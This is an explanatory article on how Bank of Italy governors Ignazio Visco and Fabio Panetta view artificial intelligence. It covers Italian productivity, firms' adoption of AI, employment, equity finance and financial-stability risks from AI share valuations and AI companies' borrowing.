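# Ignazio Visco and Fabio Panetta, governors of the Bank of Italy, on artificial intelligence

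## The governor's office and Visco's views on technology

The Bank of Italy (Banca d'Italia) is Italy's central bank. It supervises banks and other financial firms, sharing the work on the largest banks with the European Central Bank (ECB). It also oversees the country's payment systems, protects the rights of bank customers and runs a large economic research department. Italy uses the euro, so the Bank does not set its own interest rates. Its head, the Governor, sits on the ECB's Governing Council, which sets rates for the whole euro area.

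Ignazio Visco joined the Bank of Italy in 1972, spent five years as chief economist of the OECD, and was Governor from November 2011 to October 2023, according to the short biography *Ignazio Visco* from LEAP, a research centre at Rome's Luiss university. Fabio Panetta succeeded him in November 2023.

The Governor's best-known speech is the Concluding Remarks (Considerazioni finali), in which he presents the Bank's annual report at the end of each May. Bankers, trade unionists and industrialists fill the hall, according to Business24's *Il giorno di Visco platea gremita per le considerazioni finali* (2023). People customarily take note of what the Governor says, according to a column in Bollettino ADAPT, *Politically (in)correct* (2023). He speaks for the Bank, so his choice of topics is a fair gauge of what it thinks important. Bank of Italy's *The Governor's Concluding Remarks* (2026),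 delivered by Panetta, mentions artificial intelligence (AI) in the second paragraph, as a driver of American growth.

Panetta has said more about AI than Visco has, mostly in 2026. Visco left office eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. As Governor, he spoke about automation and digital technology, and occasionally used machine learning as an example. He gave his lectures on AI itself after leaving office, when he no longer spoke for the Bank.

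### What Visco said as Governor

Visco came to the subject of technology through an older problem, Italy's failure to grow. In the mid-2010s he spoke in Bologna at the fortieth anniversary of Prometeia, an economic analysis company. He argued that rich countries had faced two shocks, globalisation and technical progress, and that Italian firms had responded poorly to the second. According to the business news site FIRSTonline, he thought employers had used looser labour laws to contain labour costs when they could have brought in new technology. The share of Italian workers who used a computer was the lowest in the OECD. He warned that the recovery then under way did not mean the growth problem had gone.

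Visco suspected that low levels of education and low investment in technology were reinforcing each other in Italy. Firms that doubt the quality of Italian schooling offer everyone low wages, which give young people little reason to study. Firms then struggle to find skilled staff, so they invest less in new technology and need fewer skilled staff. A study at the Bank, which FIRSTonline says he cited, attributed to this interaction almost half of the gap between Italy and Germany in the share of graduates. If that is right, a subsidy for machines or for universities alone would do less than its backers hope, because firms' investment and young people's decisions to study depend on each other.

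On jobs, Visco started from John Maynard Keynes's 1930 description of "technological unemployment" as a temporary phase of adjustment. Over a century the share of Italians working in agriculture had fallen from 60 to 4 per cent, and other work had taken its place. But he worried about the length of the transition. In Bologna he asked who would buy what the machines produced if they cut jobs and wages, even for a time. He expected strong pressure to redesign redistribution. The pressure might be greater in Italy, where the welfare system was built around the full-time permanent employee and people with weak ties to work had no general income support. He also wanted ways to share out working time, with periods of training between periods of work.

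As Governor, Visco came closest to discussing AI in a speech in Milan on 31 January 2020 to the Centesimus Annus Pro Pontifice Foundation, a Vatican foundation for Catholic social teaching. In the speech, *Education in the digital world*, Visco (2020) observed that machines had begun to take over work with data and information, for which people had once seemed indispensable. His examples were language courses that use machine learning (software that improves by finding patterns in data), bots that handle a customer's first enquiry, and virtual assistants.

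Visco thought mass unemployment was unlikely. The United States, Japan and Germany were at the technological frontier, and their unemployment rates were close to historic lows. That was good evidence about the automation of the 2010s, but much weaker evidence about machines that write and reason, which hardly existed at the time. Visco expected the lasting damage to be to the mix of jobs and to working hours. Employment had grown in high-paid jobs and in low-paid ones in food service, home help and security, while clerical, sales and skilled manual jobs in the middle had shrunk. Many people worked more than 48 hours a week, while others wanted more hours but could find only part-time jobs.

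His answer was education. He expected people to concentrate on creative tasks, such as developing new products and adapting existing ones to customers, once machines did the routine and data-driven work. He therefore wanted schools to add the arts to science and mathematics, stop relying mainly on silent listening, and teach pupils to "learn to learn". The need was more urgent in Europe, where he expected the population aged 20 to 64 to fall by about 30 million by 2045, including 6 million in Italy.

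The same speech contains most of what Visco said in office about the risks that algorithms pose to customers. Online shops, social networks and financial firms collect personal data and feed them to programs that profile people and predict their behaviour. Profiling lets a firm tailor its services, but it can also discriminate, and Visco pointed to American cases involving ethnicity and gender. Customers were badly placed to notice, as only about 30 per cent of Italian respondents showed sufficient financial knowledge in a survey that used an OECD method, against an average of 48 per cent in the G20 group of large economies. Visco noted that EU data protection law gives people the right to refuse a decision based solely on automated processing, which in finance covers credit and insurance. Customers have to invoke this right themselves, and he saw financial education as the way to make them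 aware of it. He did not discuss trading by AI or banks' dependence on a few technology suppliers in the speech.

Visco's remarks on digital finance in those years dealt with other subjects. In June 2021 he joined a panel at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, and *Back to The Future of Money* (Visco, 2021) was about new forms of money. In the spring of 2023 he discussed bank runs, after several American regional banks had failed. In his last Concluding Remarks (Banca d'Italia, *Considerazioni finali del Governatore*, 2023), he blamed the failures chiefly on bad management, exposure to rising interest rates and large uninsured deposits. He said technology had probably made things worse, because fear about the banks had spread quickly through digital channels and depositors could move their money easily. Italy had seen no abnormal outflows. Still,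 he listed among the open questions for regulators whether the rules on banks' liquid reserves should take account of faster withdrawals, and said the Bank's supervisors were examining how technology affected banks' business models. The passage does not mention AI, but Visco raised the concern about speed again in his later remarks on AI.

In that speech, he also repeated his view that innovation and open markets had been an extraordinary opportunity for development but had made jobs less stable in rich countries and incomes less equal in some of them. He thought governments had failed to respond adequately. On 31 October 2023, at the end of his term, Visco (2023) again argued in *Scelte consapevoli, educazione, responsabilità. La sfida del risparmio per le nuove generazioni* that protecting people's savings takes more than regulation. As Governor, he said very little about how the law should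 treat AI.

Others at the Bank said more. Panetta (2018), then Deputy Governor, opened a workshop on machine learning for central banks. Perrazzelli (2022), in *Challenges for the evolving financial system*, put AI and credit scoring first among the innovations the Bank was studying in depth. The Director General, Luigi Federico Signorini, gave the fullest treatment in Florence, five weeks before Visco left. Signorini (2023), in *Economia digitale*, discussed large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. He found that they could not check facts or sources, tended to be superficial and depended heavily on how the user phrased the question, though he acknowledged that some of this might improve quickly. He judged them partly a substitute for human work and partly a complement to it. Fears of long-run mass unemployment seemed unfounded to him, but he thought temporary and concentrated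 harm should be taken seriously. In discussing the delay between the loss of old jobs and the arrival of new ones, he cited Visco's 2015 book.

### After office: AI as one technology among several

On 15 December 2023, six weeks after stepping down as governor, Visco gave a lecture on the future of Europe at the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei, Italy's national academy of sciences. The lecture is based on the idea of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads to most industries and changes how they work. The standard examples are the steam engine and electricity. In *Un futuro per l'Europa*, Visco (2023) applied the term to the internet and then, without singling out AI, to a group of newer technologies: AI, fast connections, quantum computing, cloud computing and renewable energy.

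The concept matters for growth because trade cannot make up for a country's lag in a technology that every industry uses. A country that makes few aircraft may simply be better at making something else, and it can trade for the aircraft it needs. Visco argued that Europe was now lagging in technologies that every industry uses. He relied on a 2022 McKinsey Global Institute study, which found Europe absent or far behind in most of these technologies, both in making them and in using them. He added that the United States spent 3.4 per cent of GDP on research and development, China 2.4 and the EU 2.3. Among the 2,500 companies with the largest research budgets, 822 American firms accounted for 40 per cent of the spending and 361 European firms for less than 18. China's share had risen from under 2 per cent in 2010 to 18.

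Labour productivity, the output per worker or per hour worked, was about 20 points lower in Europe than in the United States, but Visco conceded that the gap had narrowed slightly over the previous ten years. This weakens the case for alarm, because Europe had been spending less on research all that time. He concluded that the danger lay mostly ahead, which is reasonable, but it makes his case a forecast for which the spending figures are only indirect evidence.

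In Naples on 18 April 2024, Visco turned to Italy. The text reworks earlier material, including *Economia, innovazione, conoscenza* (Visco, 2020), a lecture from his time as Governor, so much of the argument predates the excitement about AI. He noted that everyone was talking about AI and repeated that experts expected many other general-purpose technologies. Italy spends less than 1.5 per cent of GDP on research, and *Capitale umano e innovazione* (Visco, 2024) traces the shortfall mainly to private firms, most of which are too small to bear the fixed costs. Relative to what it spends on research, however, Italy produces about twice as many highly cited publications as France or Germany.

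The figures on skills are worse. In the OECD's 2022 tests of fifteen-year-olds, 30 per cent of Italian pupils, and 45 per cent of those in the south, fell short of the minimum level in mathematics. In tests of adults from the previous decade, about 70 per cent of Italians seemed unable to understand long and complex texts properly, against an OECD average of about 50 per cent. Visco did not connect these figures to AI in particular, but they are relevant to it because a worker who cannot follow a long text would struggle to check one that a machine has written.

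His fullest written treatment of AI and jobs is a lecture of 12 November 2025 in Turin, which first discusses demography at length. Italy will lose more than 7 million people of working age by 2050. Visco (2025), in *Un sostenibile "lungo periodo"*, calculated that if productivity and the employment rate stayed as they are, output per head would fall by about 0.6 per cent a year and total output would shrink to four fifths of today's level. More work by women, young people and immigrants would help, but almost certainly not enough, and output per hour has hardly moved since 2000. Labour-saving technology is therefore partly a relief, because robots can make up for shortages of workers in some industries.

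On AI, Visco returned to an argument from the 1970s and 1980s. The economist Wassily Leontief predicted enormous unemployment and recalled what happened to horses when tractors and lorries arrived. Visco contrasted him with Herbert Simon, a social scientist and AI pioneer, who had written in 1977 that relative prices would keep both people and machines fully employed, whatever their relative productivity. The reasoning behind such arguments is that machines cost money and are limited in supply, so it pays to use them where their advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people, at whatever wage makes hiring them worthwhile. The weakness is that this wage could be too low to live on, and horses lost their place because their work came to be worth less than their feed. Simon accepted that wages might fall too far for a while, but expected them to rise eventually along with productivity.

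The computer scientist Nils Nilsson, writing in 1984, was less sure. He thought it would be "foolish and tragic", in Visco's Italian rendering, to slow automation down, and wanted people to leave work gradually, with shared jobs, shorter weeks and more income from shares and public transfers. Visco does not choose between the three. He expects AI to raise productivity, probably by a lot in the long run, but regards its effects on employment, and still more on the distribution of income, as very uncertain. He cites both Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate of the gains is small, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, whose estimate is several times larger. He thinks there is "perhaps" no cause for alarm about the supply of jobs, but he is firmer about distribution and the power of the multinational monopolies, which he thinks nobody should play down. His position throughout is close to that of an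 American commission of 1966, which he mentions in a footnote recalling the Italian economist Federico Caffè, who had quoted it. The commission held that high unemployment came from passive public policy and was not an inevitable result of technical change.

### The Lincei lecture of May 2026

In 2026 Visco gave whole lectures on AI. He spoke on economic policy and AI in Pisa on 3 February, as announced in Scuola Normale Superiore's *Politica economica e intelligenza artificiale* (2026), and then at the Lincei in Rome. Accademia dei Lincei's *The AI and the global economy*, an English summary of the Rome lecture, is undated and places the event "this morning". It almost certainly describes the lecture announced for 8 May 2026 at 11 a.m. in the poster, Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei's *Politica economica e intelligenza artificiale* (2026). The academy wrote the summary, so its stronger phrases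 may not be Visco's.

Visco now compared only AI to electricity and the steam engine, whereas in 2023 he had also included quantum computing and the cloud. Panetta builds on the same comparison to argue for adopting AI. Visco also claimed that AI is transforming the world economy potentially ten times faster than the internet did. The Accademia dei Lincei gives no source for this figure and does not specify whether it refers to the number of users, the growth of output or the loss of old jobs. It does not appear in the Turin lecture six months earlier.

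In his 2020 speech Visco noted that the share of the world's population using the internet had risen from 7 to over 50 per cent in twenty years. At ten times that speed, AI use would grow by the same amount in two years. Use can spread very quickly because AI reaches people through phones and connections they already have. The comparison with electricity suggests that output would respond more slowly. Signorini pointed out in Florence that the passage from steam to electricity took several decades, and that the technology for remote work lay largely unused until the pandemic forced firms to adopt it. AI could be quicker than either. But "ten times" is at best a rough description of how fast the technology is arriving, and it would be a mistake to use it as a forecast of growth.

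In 2020 Visco had expected machines to take over routine tasks and leave the creative ones to people. By May 2026, according to the Accademia dei Lincei, he saw generative AI replacing highly cognitive tasks and putting pressure on the middle class and skilled workers as well as on routine jobs. The gains would tend to go to the owners of data and computing infrastructure. Without adequate policies, real wages could stagnate for most people even while productivity rose. Simon had thought this would be temporary, but Visco no longer seems to expect it to end by itself.

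He was also more explicit about finance than he had been in office. He argued that AI makes trading and lending more efficient, but that firms using similar models may behave like a herd. If many of them read a signal the same way, they sell together, and the fall in price becomes a new signal to sell. Many models are also black boxes, whose workings even their users cannot inspect, so neither a customer nor a supervisor can easily find out why a decision was made. Visco wanted regulators to act early and to insist on human oversight that can catch a model's errors and keep automated decisions within the law. The academy's account does not discuss how a person could oversee a system that trades in fractions of a second, the case in which his proposal is hardest to carry out.

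Visco had urged most of the remedies for years: more investment in education, retraining throughout working life, and teaching the humanities alongside technical subjects, for jobs that need empathy and critical judgement. The newer ones concern Europe, which depends on foreign technological infrastructure and invests less in research than its main competitors. According to the Accademia dei Lincei, he proposed helping innovative start-ups and considering joint European research centres. He also called for more international cooperation, so that the race between the United States and China does not split the world market.

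## Panetta on productivity, adoption and jobs

Panetta's central claim about AI is that Italy can gain a great deal from it despite having done little to invent it. He made the argument most fully in the Concluding Remarks of 29 May 2026. Five large American firms hold about three quarters of the world's computing capacity. Most general-purpose models come from the United States, China is catching up fast and Europe lags. But in past technological revolutions, he said, the greatest gains often went to those who adopted and applied a technology rather than those who invented it. A country without frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) can therefore still do well if its firms adopt AI quickly and build it into their production. Rossi (2026) reports in *Bankitalia, Panetta avverte* that he returned to the theme in Kyiv in September, saying that those who integrate AI may also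 gain an advantage in investment.

Panetta's argument depends mostly on his claim about past revolutions, for which he gave no source. The nearest precedent, information technology, supports it only in part. *L'adozione dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Bellomarini, Bertolotti and colleagues, 2026), a paper by ten economists at the Bank, reviews research that attributes much of the productivity gap between the United States and Europe to how well firms adopted and used computers. But the United States also invented the technology, and part of its faster growth after the mid-1990s came from the industries that produced it. The precedent is therefore good evidence that slow adopters fall behind, but weaker evidence that adopters do better than inventors.

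*AI meets trade* (2026), a modelling study of OECD and G20 economies, estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to real income per head over the next decade. Even slow adopters would gain something, because they could buy cheaper imports from countries that adopt AI faster. But they need strong adoption at home to stay competitive, especially in the industries most exposed to AI. This supports Panetta's conclusion.

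The concentration of suppliers is a bigger problem for Panetta's argument than he allows. A supplier with market power can raise prices and keep part of what its customers gain. Bellomarini and colleagues warn that suppliers could capture subsidies for adoption by charging more, and that governments find it hard to correct such distortions when the suppliers are foreign. At the end of his speech Panetta said that AI must not serve the concentration of technological power, but he did not discuss how much adopters would have to pay for AI.

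### How many Italian firms use AI

The Bank surveys firms with at least 20 workers. The share using AI doubled to 27 per cent in 2025 and reached 32 per cent by early 2026, which Panetta rounded to 30. Only about 5 per cent use it intensively. Most of the firms that use generative AI use it to write text, and just over half also use chatbots, AI agents or tools that write computer code. Panetta complained that simple applications make individuals more productive without changing how the business works.

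Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, gives a much lower figure of 16 per cent of Italian firms in 2025, compared with 20 per cent in the EU and 26 per cent in Germany. Its survey includes firms with 10 to 19 workers, which the Bank leaves out. Small firms use AI less, and Italy has many of them. The Bank's newest figure is also a year more recent, which accounts for about 5 of the 16 points between the two surveys. The rest must come mainly from firm size and the wording of the questions. Eurostat's figure is better for comparing countries.

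The paper by Bellomarini and colleagues compares Italian, German and Spanish firms that answered the same questions in 2025. The German and Spanish firms were more likely to use generative AI, but the difference lay in limited or experimental use. The share of intensive users was below 4 per cent in all three countries. If the large gains come from intensive use, as Panetta believes, Italy was not yet far behind in the kind of use that matters most. But experimenting may lead firms to intensive use, and the Bank of Italy says in the notes to his speech that the latest analyses show Italy falling further behind.

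Panetta fears a repeat of the 1990s, when Italian firms were slow to adopt information technology and productivity suffered for decades. He relies on a 2020 study by the economists Fabiano Schivardi and Tom Schmitz. In their model, the arrival of computers combined with inefficient management accounts for 35 per cent of the productivity gap that opened between Italy and Germany from 1995 to 2008.

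### What AI could add to productivity

Panetta said that AI could raise labour productivity by 0.2 percentage points a year if firms adopt it slowly, and by more than 1 point if it spreads rapidly and widely. The figures come from *Shock propagation and economic policies in the Italian production network* (Bertolotti, Linarello and Zoi, 2026), which models the Italian economy as 98 industries that buy from one another.

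Economists usually make such estimates by multiplying four numbers: the share of tasks that AI could affect, the share of those in which using it would be profitable, the cost saving in each, and the weight of labour in the work concerned. Acemoglu, whose low estimate Visco had cited, uses 0.199, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.57. Their product is 0.007, or 0.7 per cent over ten years and 0.07 points a year. Aghion and Bunel use 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and the same 0.57, and get 0.68 points a year. About half of the tenfold difference comes from the share of tasks that AI could affect.

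The next step is to trace how gains in one industry spread to others. When a component maker becomes more productive, its prices fall, its customers' costs fall, and they buy more. Gains in industries that supply many others therefore spread further than gains in industries that sell to consumers. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), at the OECD, traced these effects for the G7 countries. Bertolotti and colleagues added more detailed data for Italy and allowed for people working more when real wages rise, which amplifies the effect.

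The figures from Acemoglu and from Aghion and Bunel are for total factor productivity, the part of output growth that does not come from more labour or capital. The OECD economists multiply such figures by 1.5 to get labour productivity, because firms also invest more when technology improves. With that conversion, the estimates compare as follows.

| Estimate | Gain in labour productivity, percentage points a year |
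| --- | --- |
| Acemoglu, converted | 0.1 |
| Aghion and Bunel, converted | 1.0 |
| OECD economists, for Italy | 0.19 (slow adoption) to 0.89 (fast) |
| Bertolotti and colleagues, for Italy | 0.2 (slow), 0.7 (medium), 1.1 (fast) |

Panetta's range is at the optimistic end. Its lowest figure is about twice Acemoglu's, and its highest is slightly above Aghion and Bunel's. Several assumptions push it up. In the model, firms pass all their savings on to customers, which firms with market power would not do, and workers move between industries more easily than Italians tend to. The model also does not fully capture productivity gains abroad, so it may overstate growth in Italian services that compete with foreign ones. However, none of the scenarios fully allows for AI that speeds up research, including research on AI. Bellomarini and colleagues think this could make the true effect larger than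 in any of the scenarios.

Output per hour in Italy's non-financial private sector has grown by only 6 per cent since the turn of the century, or a little over 0.2 per cent a year. Even slow adoption of AI would nearly double that rate.

The productivity gains would have to offset a shrinking workforce. In the Concluding Remarks of 30 May 2025, Panetta had warned that Italy's GDP would fall by 11 per cent between 2024 and 2040 if productivity did not grow and employment rates did not change. *The demographic mine on labour*, in Il Sole 24 Ore, explains that the fall would come from the loss of about five million people of working age. Gains of 0.2 points a year would add about 3 per cent over the sixteen years, leaving GDP in 2040 about 8 per cent below its 2024 level. Gains of 1 point a year would add about 17 per cent, leaving GDP 4 per cent higher. To match its 2024 level in 2040, GDP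 would need gains of just over 0.7 points a year, almost exactly the rate in the medium scenario.

So Panetta was right to say that AI could more than offset the decline, and to limit the claim to the most favourable scenario. But the scenarios cover ten years, while the decline is spread over sixteen. Gains of 1.1 percentage points a year would add about 12 per cent to GDP over ten years. If the gains then stopped, GDP in 2040 would still be about 1 per cent lower than in 2024.

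The Bank's own data show little sign of these gains so far. Bellomarini and colleagues followed about 900 firms from 2022 to 2026 and compared those that had adopted AI with similar firms that had not yet adopted it. They found no systematic effect on sales per worker, employment or investment. Among the firms using AI, 70 per cent said it had not affected labour productivity, although half expected it to within three years. The economists point out that reorganisation costs money before it brings returns, and that two years may be too short for any effect to appear.

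Other researchers do find gains. *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, a study of more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States, reports that adopting AI raises labour productivity by 4 per cent, with most of the benefit in medium and large firms. Because better firms tend to adopt AI first, the study isolates the effect of AI by predicting European firms' adoption from that of similar American firms. Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026), in *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, also found higher productivity among Italian adopters, in a sample of firms with at least 50 employees. A one-off gain of 4 per cent at every firm, spread over a decade, would add 0.4 points a year to productivity growth, between the slow and medium scenarios. The fast scenario would require larger gains, from either deeper reorganisation or better AI.

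Panetta (2026) expects AI to improve. In *Finance for innovation and artificial intelligence as drivers of development*, presented at a conference that the Bank held with the European Investment Bank on 2 July, he pointed to AI agents that carry out complex tasks with little supervision, and to portable devices with computing power that recently required specialised infrastructure. He expected these advances to lower costs and speed up adoption. The firms in the surveys had mostly adopted earlier and simpler tools, so the surveys are a poor guide to the effects of agents.

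### Obstacles for small firms, and his remedies

A small firm that wants to use AI has to pay most of the cost at the start. It needs people who can choose a suitable product, reorganise the work around it, handle the legal risks and keep data confidential. In Eurostat's 2025 survey, 10 per cent of Italian firms had considered AI but not adopted it. Their main reason was a lack of skills, followed by regulatory uncertainty and poor data. Hardly any said AI would be of no use to them. Another 16 per cent already used AI, so about three quarters of firms had apparently never considered it, and the survey does not show why.

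Panetta argues for public intervention because firms' decisions to adopt AI depend on one another. A firm that adopts AI also benefits its suppliers and customers, but it considers only its own return. When few firms buy, and each wants something different, specialised providers have little reason to enter the market. Small firms must then choose between general tools that do not fit their work and custom systems they cannot afford, which discourages them from buying. Bellomarini and colleagues describe this as a trap that a temporary push could break. Sometimes the push could cost very little. In an Italian study they cite, firms changed their plans after learning how many similar firms had adopted AI.

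Panetta wants targeted measures rather than generic subsidies. The first is technology transfer, through public centres that help firms find the right tools. Italy has such centres, but they are scattered and poorly funded. Its Competence Centres received €186 million in total from 2019 to 2025, while Germany's Fraunhofer institutes receive €2.2 billion in public money a year. Panetta also points to Singapore, where the state shares the cost of pilot projects that start from a firm's actual problem.

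He also wants the state to be the first large customer for new applications in health care, energy, security and transport. This gives providers a market and lets other firms see whether the product works. One method is to pay several companies to develop competing solutions, without committing to buy any of them. Suppliers could again respond by charging more, so Bellomarini and colleagues recommend competitive tenders and open standards. The remaining measures are access to Italy's powerful public computers, secure sharing of data along supply chains, clear rules and more risk capital.

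Panetta says that none of this requires large amounts of public money, since even the most active countries rarely spend more than 0.5 per cent of GDP on AI. For Italy that would still be a substantial sum, equal to half the amount by which its public spending on education falls short of the EU average.

Schivardi and Schmitz, whose study Panetta uses for his warning about the 1990s, also modelled which policies would have closed the gap. In their model, subsidies for computers or education were not enough, and only policies that dealt directly with bad management worked. Panetta mentions managerial skills as an obstacle, and advice from a technology centre could help a willing manager. But shared computing and public contracts do little to improve management in a firm whose owner promotes relatives or never measures results. Bellomarini and colleagues list management training among their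 priorities, and on this evidence it should rank higher.

### Why he wants more equity finance

On 2 July Panetta said that the investment AI requires is largely intangible: research, software, data, skills and organisation. Two weeks later, in his speech to the Italian Banking Association, *The economic and financial system amidst uncertainty and innovation* (Panetta, 2026), he gave two reasons why banks are badly suited to financing it.

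One is the way a loan pays out. A bank that lends €100,000 at 5 per cent earns €5,000 in a year if the project succeeds, however large the project's profits, and can lose the whole sum if it fails. It therefore needs about twenty successes to make up for one such failure. A shareholder can lose everything too, but shares in the profits, so one very successful project can cover the losses on several that fail.

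The other reason is that intangible assets make poor collateral. A bank can seize and sell a building or a lorry, but software written for one company's warehouse may be worth nothing to anyone else, and an outsider can hardly tell what it is worth to the company. Panetta cited American research that attributes almost half of the fall in business lending's share of bank balance sheets to the growth of intangible investment.

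Private equity and venture capital funds, which buy stakes in companies that are not listed on a stock exchange, fill this gap elsewhere. Worldwide, their assets tripled between 2014 and 2025 to $10 trillion, but in Italy they are small. Much of their money there goes into reorganising established companies or starting new ones, and too little into helping promising firms grow to industrial scale. Many firms go abroad at that stage. Insurers and pension funds, which can wait years for a return, hold only 0.5 and 0.7 per cent of their investments in private equity.

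Panetta argues that the market stays small because small investors lack the expertise to choose funds and large ones cannot find enough Italian funds to choose from. He does not blame regulation. He proposes funds of funds, which pool money and spread it over many managers, with public money to attract private investors. He would also simplify the tax incentives for household savers and integrate Europe's capital markets. In a set of papers on Italy, the IMF (2026) similarly links thin markets for risk capital to slow innovation and weak intangible investment.

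The argument is convincing for companies that develop AI applications and need to grow. It applies less well to the much larger number of small firms that would only use them, since a firm with cash but no one who understands the software does not need venture capital. Panetta himself says Italian firms have significant resources of their own, and those that decided against AI mainly cited a lack of skills.

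### Jobs and skills

Like Visco, Panetta accepts that AI, unlike earlier technologies, can perform highly cognitive tasks. But he finds reassurance in history, because new occupations have accounted for half of American employment growth since the turn of the century, and 60 per cent of workers perform tasks that did not exist 80 years ago.

He adds an argument from the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became worth using for more purposes. In the same way, people could buy more services as they become cheaper, which would keep workers employed, but this depends on how strongly demand responds. If AI halves the labour needed to draft a contract, clients must want at least twice as many contracts to keep employment in drafting from falling. Demand may grow that much for software,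 where it has seemed almost unlimited, but this is less likely for payroll or tax returns, which a firm needs only so often.

The historical evidence has a similar limit. One of the two studies he cites for it covers the years from 1940 to 2018, when machines took over physical and routine work and people moved to tasks the machines could not do. New tasks will certainly appear again, but a system that can learn cognitive work in general may be able to take on many of them as soon as they arise. Panetta expects that people will still interpret results, exercise judgement and make sure that processes are reliable. This is plausible for now, but these are also cognitive tasks, and he gives no reason why AI would not become able to do them.

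Early data show less disruption than this reasoning would suggest. The study of 12,000 firms found no loss of jobs at firms that adopted AI. Ropele and Tagliabracci found that Italian adopters employed more white-collar and fewer blue-collar workers, with no change in the total, the opposite of what one would expect if AI were already replacing office staff. Bertolotti and colleagues' model produces a slight rise in employment, but it assumes that workers can move readily to the industries that need them, which is in doubt. All this evidence either covers the first years of generative AI or depends on a model's assumptions. Staff analysis cited in a 2024 ECB speech put about 25 per cent of European jobs in occupations highly exposed to automation by AI, and another 30 per cent in those with medium exposure.

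Panetta also warned that highly skilled workers could benefit most, which would widen inequality. Within a single task, however, less skilled workers often gain more. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) reports productivity gains of 21 to 67 per cent for junior software developers and 7 to 26 per cent for senior ones. But if AI can do most of a junior's work, employers may hire fewer juniors, and the BIS notes that entry-level jobs may be more exposed. Panetta's warning could therefore prove right even if AI raises the productivity of junior workers most.

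This would be serious in Italy, where young people already do badly. In *Investire nel futuro*, a lecture that opened the academic year at the University of Messina on 15 January, Panetta (2026) argued for investment in young people, innovation and human capital. A young German graduate earns 80 per cent more than an Italian one, according to Marroni's *Bankitalia, Panetta*. Panetta also warned about the emigration of talented young people (Reuters, *Demographic crisis and brain drain major threats to Italy's economy, Panetta says*, 2026). In May he added that more than 100,000 young graduates had left between 2020 and 2024, or about 78,000 net of those who returned.

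Like Visco, Panetta thinks weak demand for skills and weak supply reinforce each other, and he wants to act on both. He wants firms to have reasons to innovate, and schools and universities to teach people to work with AI. He values the humanities as well as technical subjects, because both can teach critical judgement. This will need more money over time, since Italy spends about 4 per cent of GDP on public education and the EU 5 per cent. In *L'appello di Panetta e il nodo irrisolto del terziario italiano*, Di Carlo and Durazzi (2026) found his analysis hard to dispute but, after looking at the past thirty years, doubted that Italian politics would deliver what he asks.

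His language about workers became starker during 2026. In May he said the transition would "not be without cost". On 2 October he said it would be painful if nobody managed it, and complained that outside universities people discuss AI's effects on finance and geopolitics more than its effects on society (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *Panetta*). In Fiuggi on 19 November he called adaptation costly and "even painful" for some firms and workers, and also urged Italians to use AI more widely (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *AI*).

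The two positions are compatible, since a country that adopts AI slowly may lose jobs to foreign competitors anyway. But the rapid adoption he relies on to offset Italy's demographic decline would also give workers the least time to adjust. His programme for firms is fairly detailed. He has also called for protection, retraining and closer links between work and lifelong learning for the workers most exposed, but has not said how much support they should get or who should pay for it.

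## Panetta on risks to markets, banks and customers

### Share prices and the debts of AI firms

Panetta began to warn about AI share prices in 2026. In 2025 he was concerned about investors' growing exposure to the United States. He told Italy's bankers that July, in *Finance and innovation for the future of the economy* (Panetta, 2025), that the sharp rise in the value of American technology companies had further increased the US market's share of the world's portfolios, but he did not say that the companies were overpriced.

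By 21 February 2026 Panetta thought that prices might not fully reflect the risks. US technology shares had risen twice as fast as the whole market since the start of 2023, and AI companies had the highest valuations. In *Trade and finance in a fragmented world*, Panetta (2026) acknowledged that many of these AI companies had sound balance sheets, plenty of cash and strong competitive positions. But they were spending heavily for revenues that would mostly come later, and competition could reduce their margins. Nobody could yet fully measure AI's effect on productivity or say who would benefit.

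Some of these companies had also started to borrow, in an industry that had previously funded investment from its own resources. Panetta pointed to the price of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. Insuring $10 million of debt issued by CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI, cost $440,000 a year at the end of October 2025 and $610,000 by February. For the software and cloud company Oracle, the cost rose from $75,000 to $160,000. Oracle's shares fell by more than 40 per cent over the same months, while those of Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose by about 10 per cent. Investors were evidently distinguishing between AI companies, which is some evidence against a general mania.

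War between the United States and Iran then pushed share prices down, but they began to recover in April and reached new peaks in some sectors. Panetta gave his most detailed warning on 15 July, in his speech to the Italian Banking Association. He said the rebound might reflect confidence, but several indicators suggested that investors were underestimating risk.

One indicator was the equity risk premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets, which had fallen to a twenty-year low. For the US market, Panetta took the average earnings of large companies over the past ten years, divided them by the price of the shares, and subtracted the real interest rate, which is the rate after expected inflation. If companies earned $3 a year for every $100 of share value and the safe real rate was 2 per cent, the premium would be 1 percentage point. A low premium gives investors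 little compensation for the risk of losses. However, when profits have risen quickly, a ten-year average understates what companies earn now and makes shares look more expensive than they are. A low premium is therefore most worrying to people who already doubt that recent profits will last.

Panetta questions whether chipmakers' profit margins will last as long as some share prices seemed to assume. Demand for AI had outrun the supply of advanced chips, which raised prices and pushed margins to exceptional levels. If a chip costs $40 to make and sells for $100 during the shortage, new supply that lowers the price by 30%, to $70, would halve the profit on each chip from $60 to $30. Higher sales would make up part of the loss, but an investor who counted on $60 a chip for years could still lose heavily, even if AI were a complete success. The new supply could come from extra capacity, from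 new competitors, especially in China, or from technology that gets around the bottleneck.

Companies that sell AI services face a similar threat from new rivals and cheaper models. The two threats need not occur together. If AI becomes cheaper, people may use so much more of it that demand for chips rises. Panetta borrows this reasoning from Jevons when he discusses jobs. Cheaper models would also help Italian firms, which would pay less for AI. A fall in share prices would be much worse for Italy if AI had raised productivity less than investors hoped, because Panetta's plans for the economy depend on those gains. He mentions both possible causes of a fall but does not distinguish between their effects on Italy.

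Debt makes it more dangerous for a company to fall short of expectations. If a company builds a $10 billion data centre out of its own profits and customers do not come, it loses money but has no debt to repay. If it borrows the whole sum at 6 per cent, it also owes $600 million a year in interest and may have to refinance when rates are higher. If lenders notice that it is in trouble, they ask for more interest, which makes the trouble worse. Panetta said that many AI companies were borrowing more on the bond market, which left them more exposed to tighter credit and lower earnings forecasts. Others had raised money by selling shares, which creates no obligation to pay interest or repay the money.

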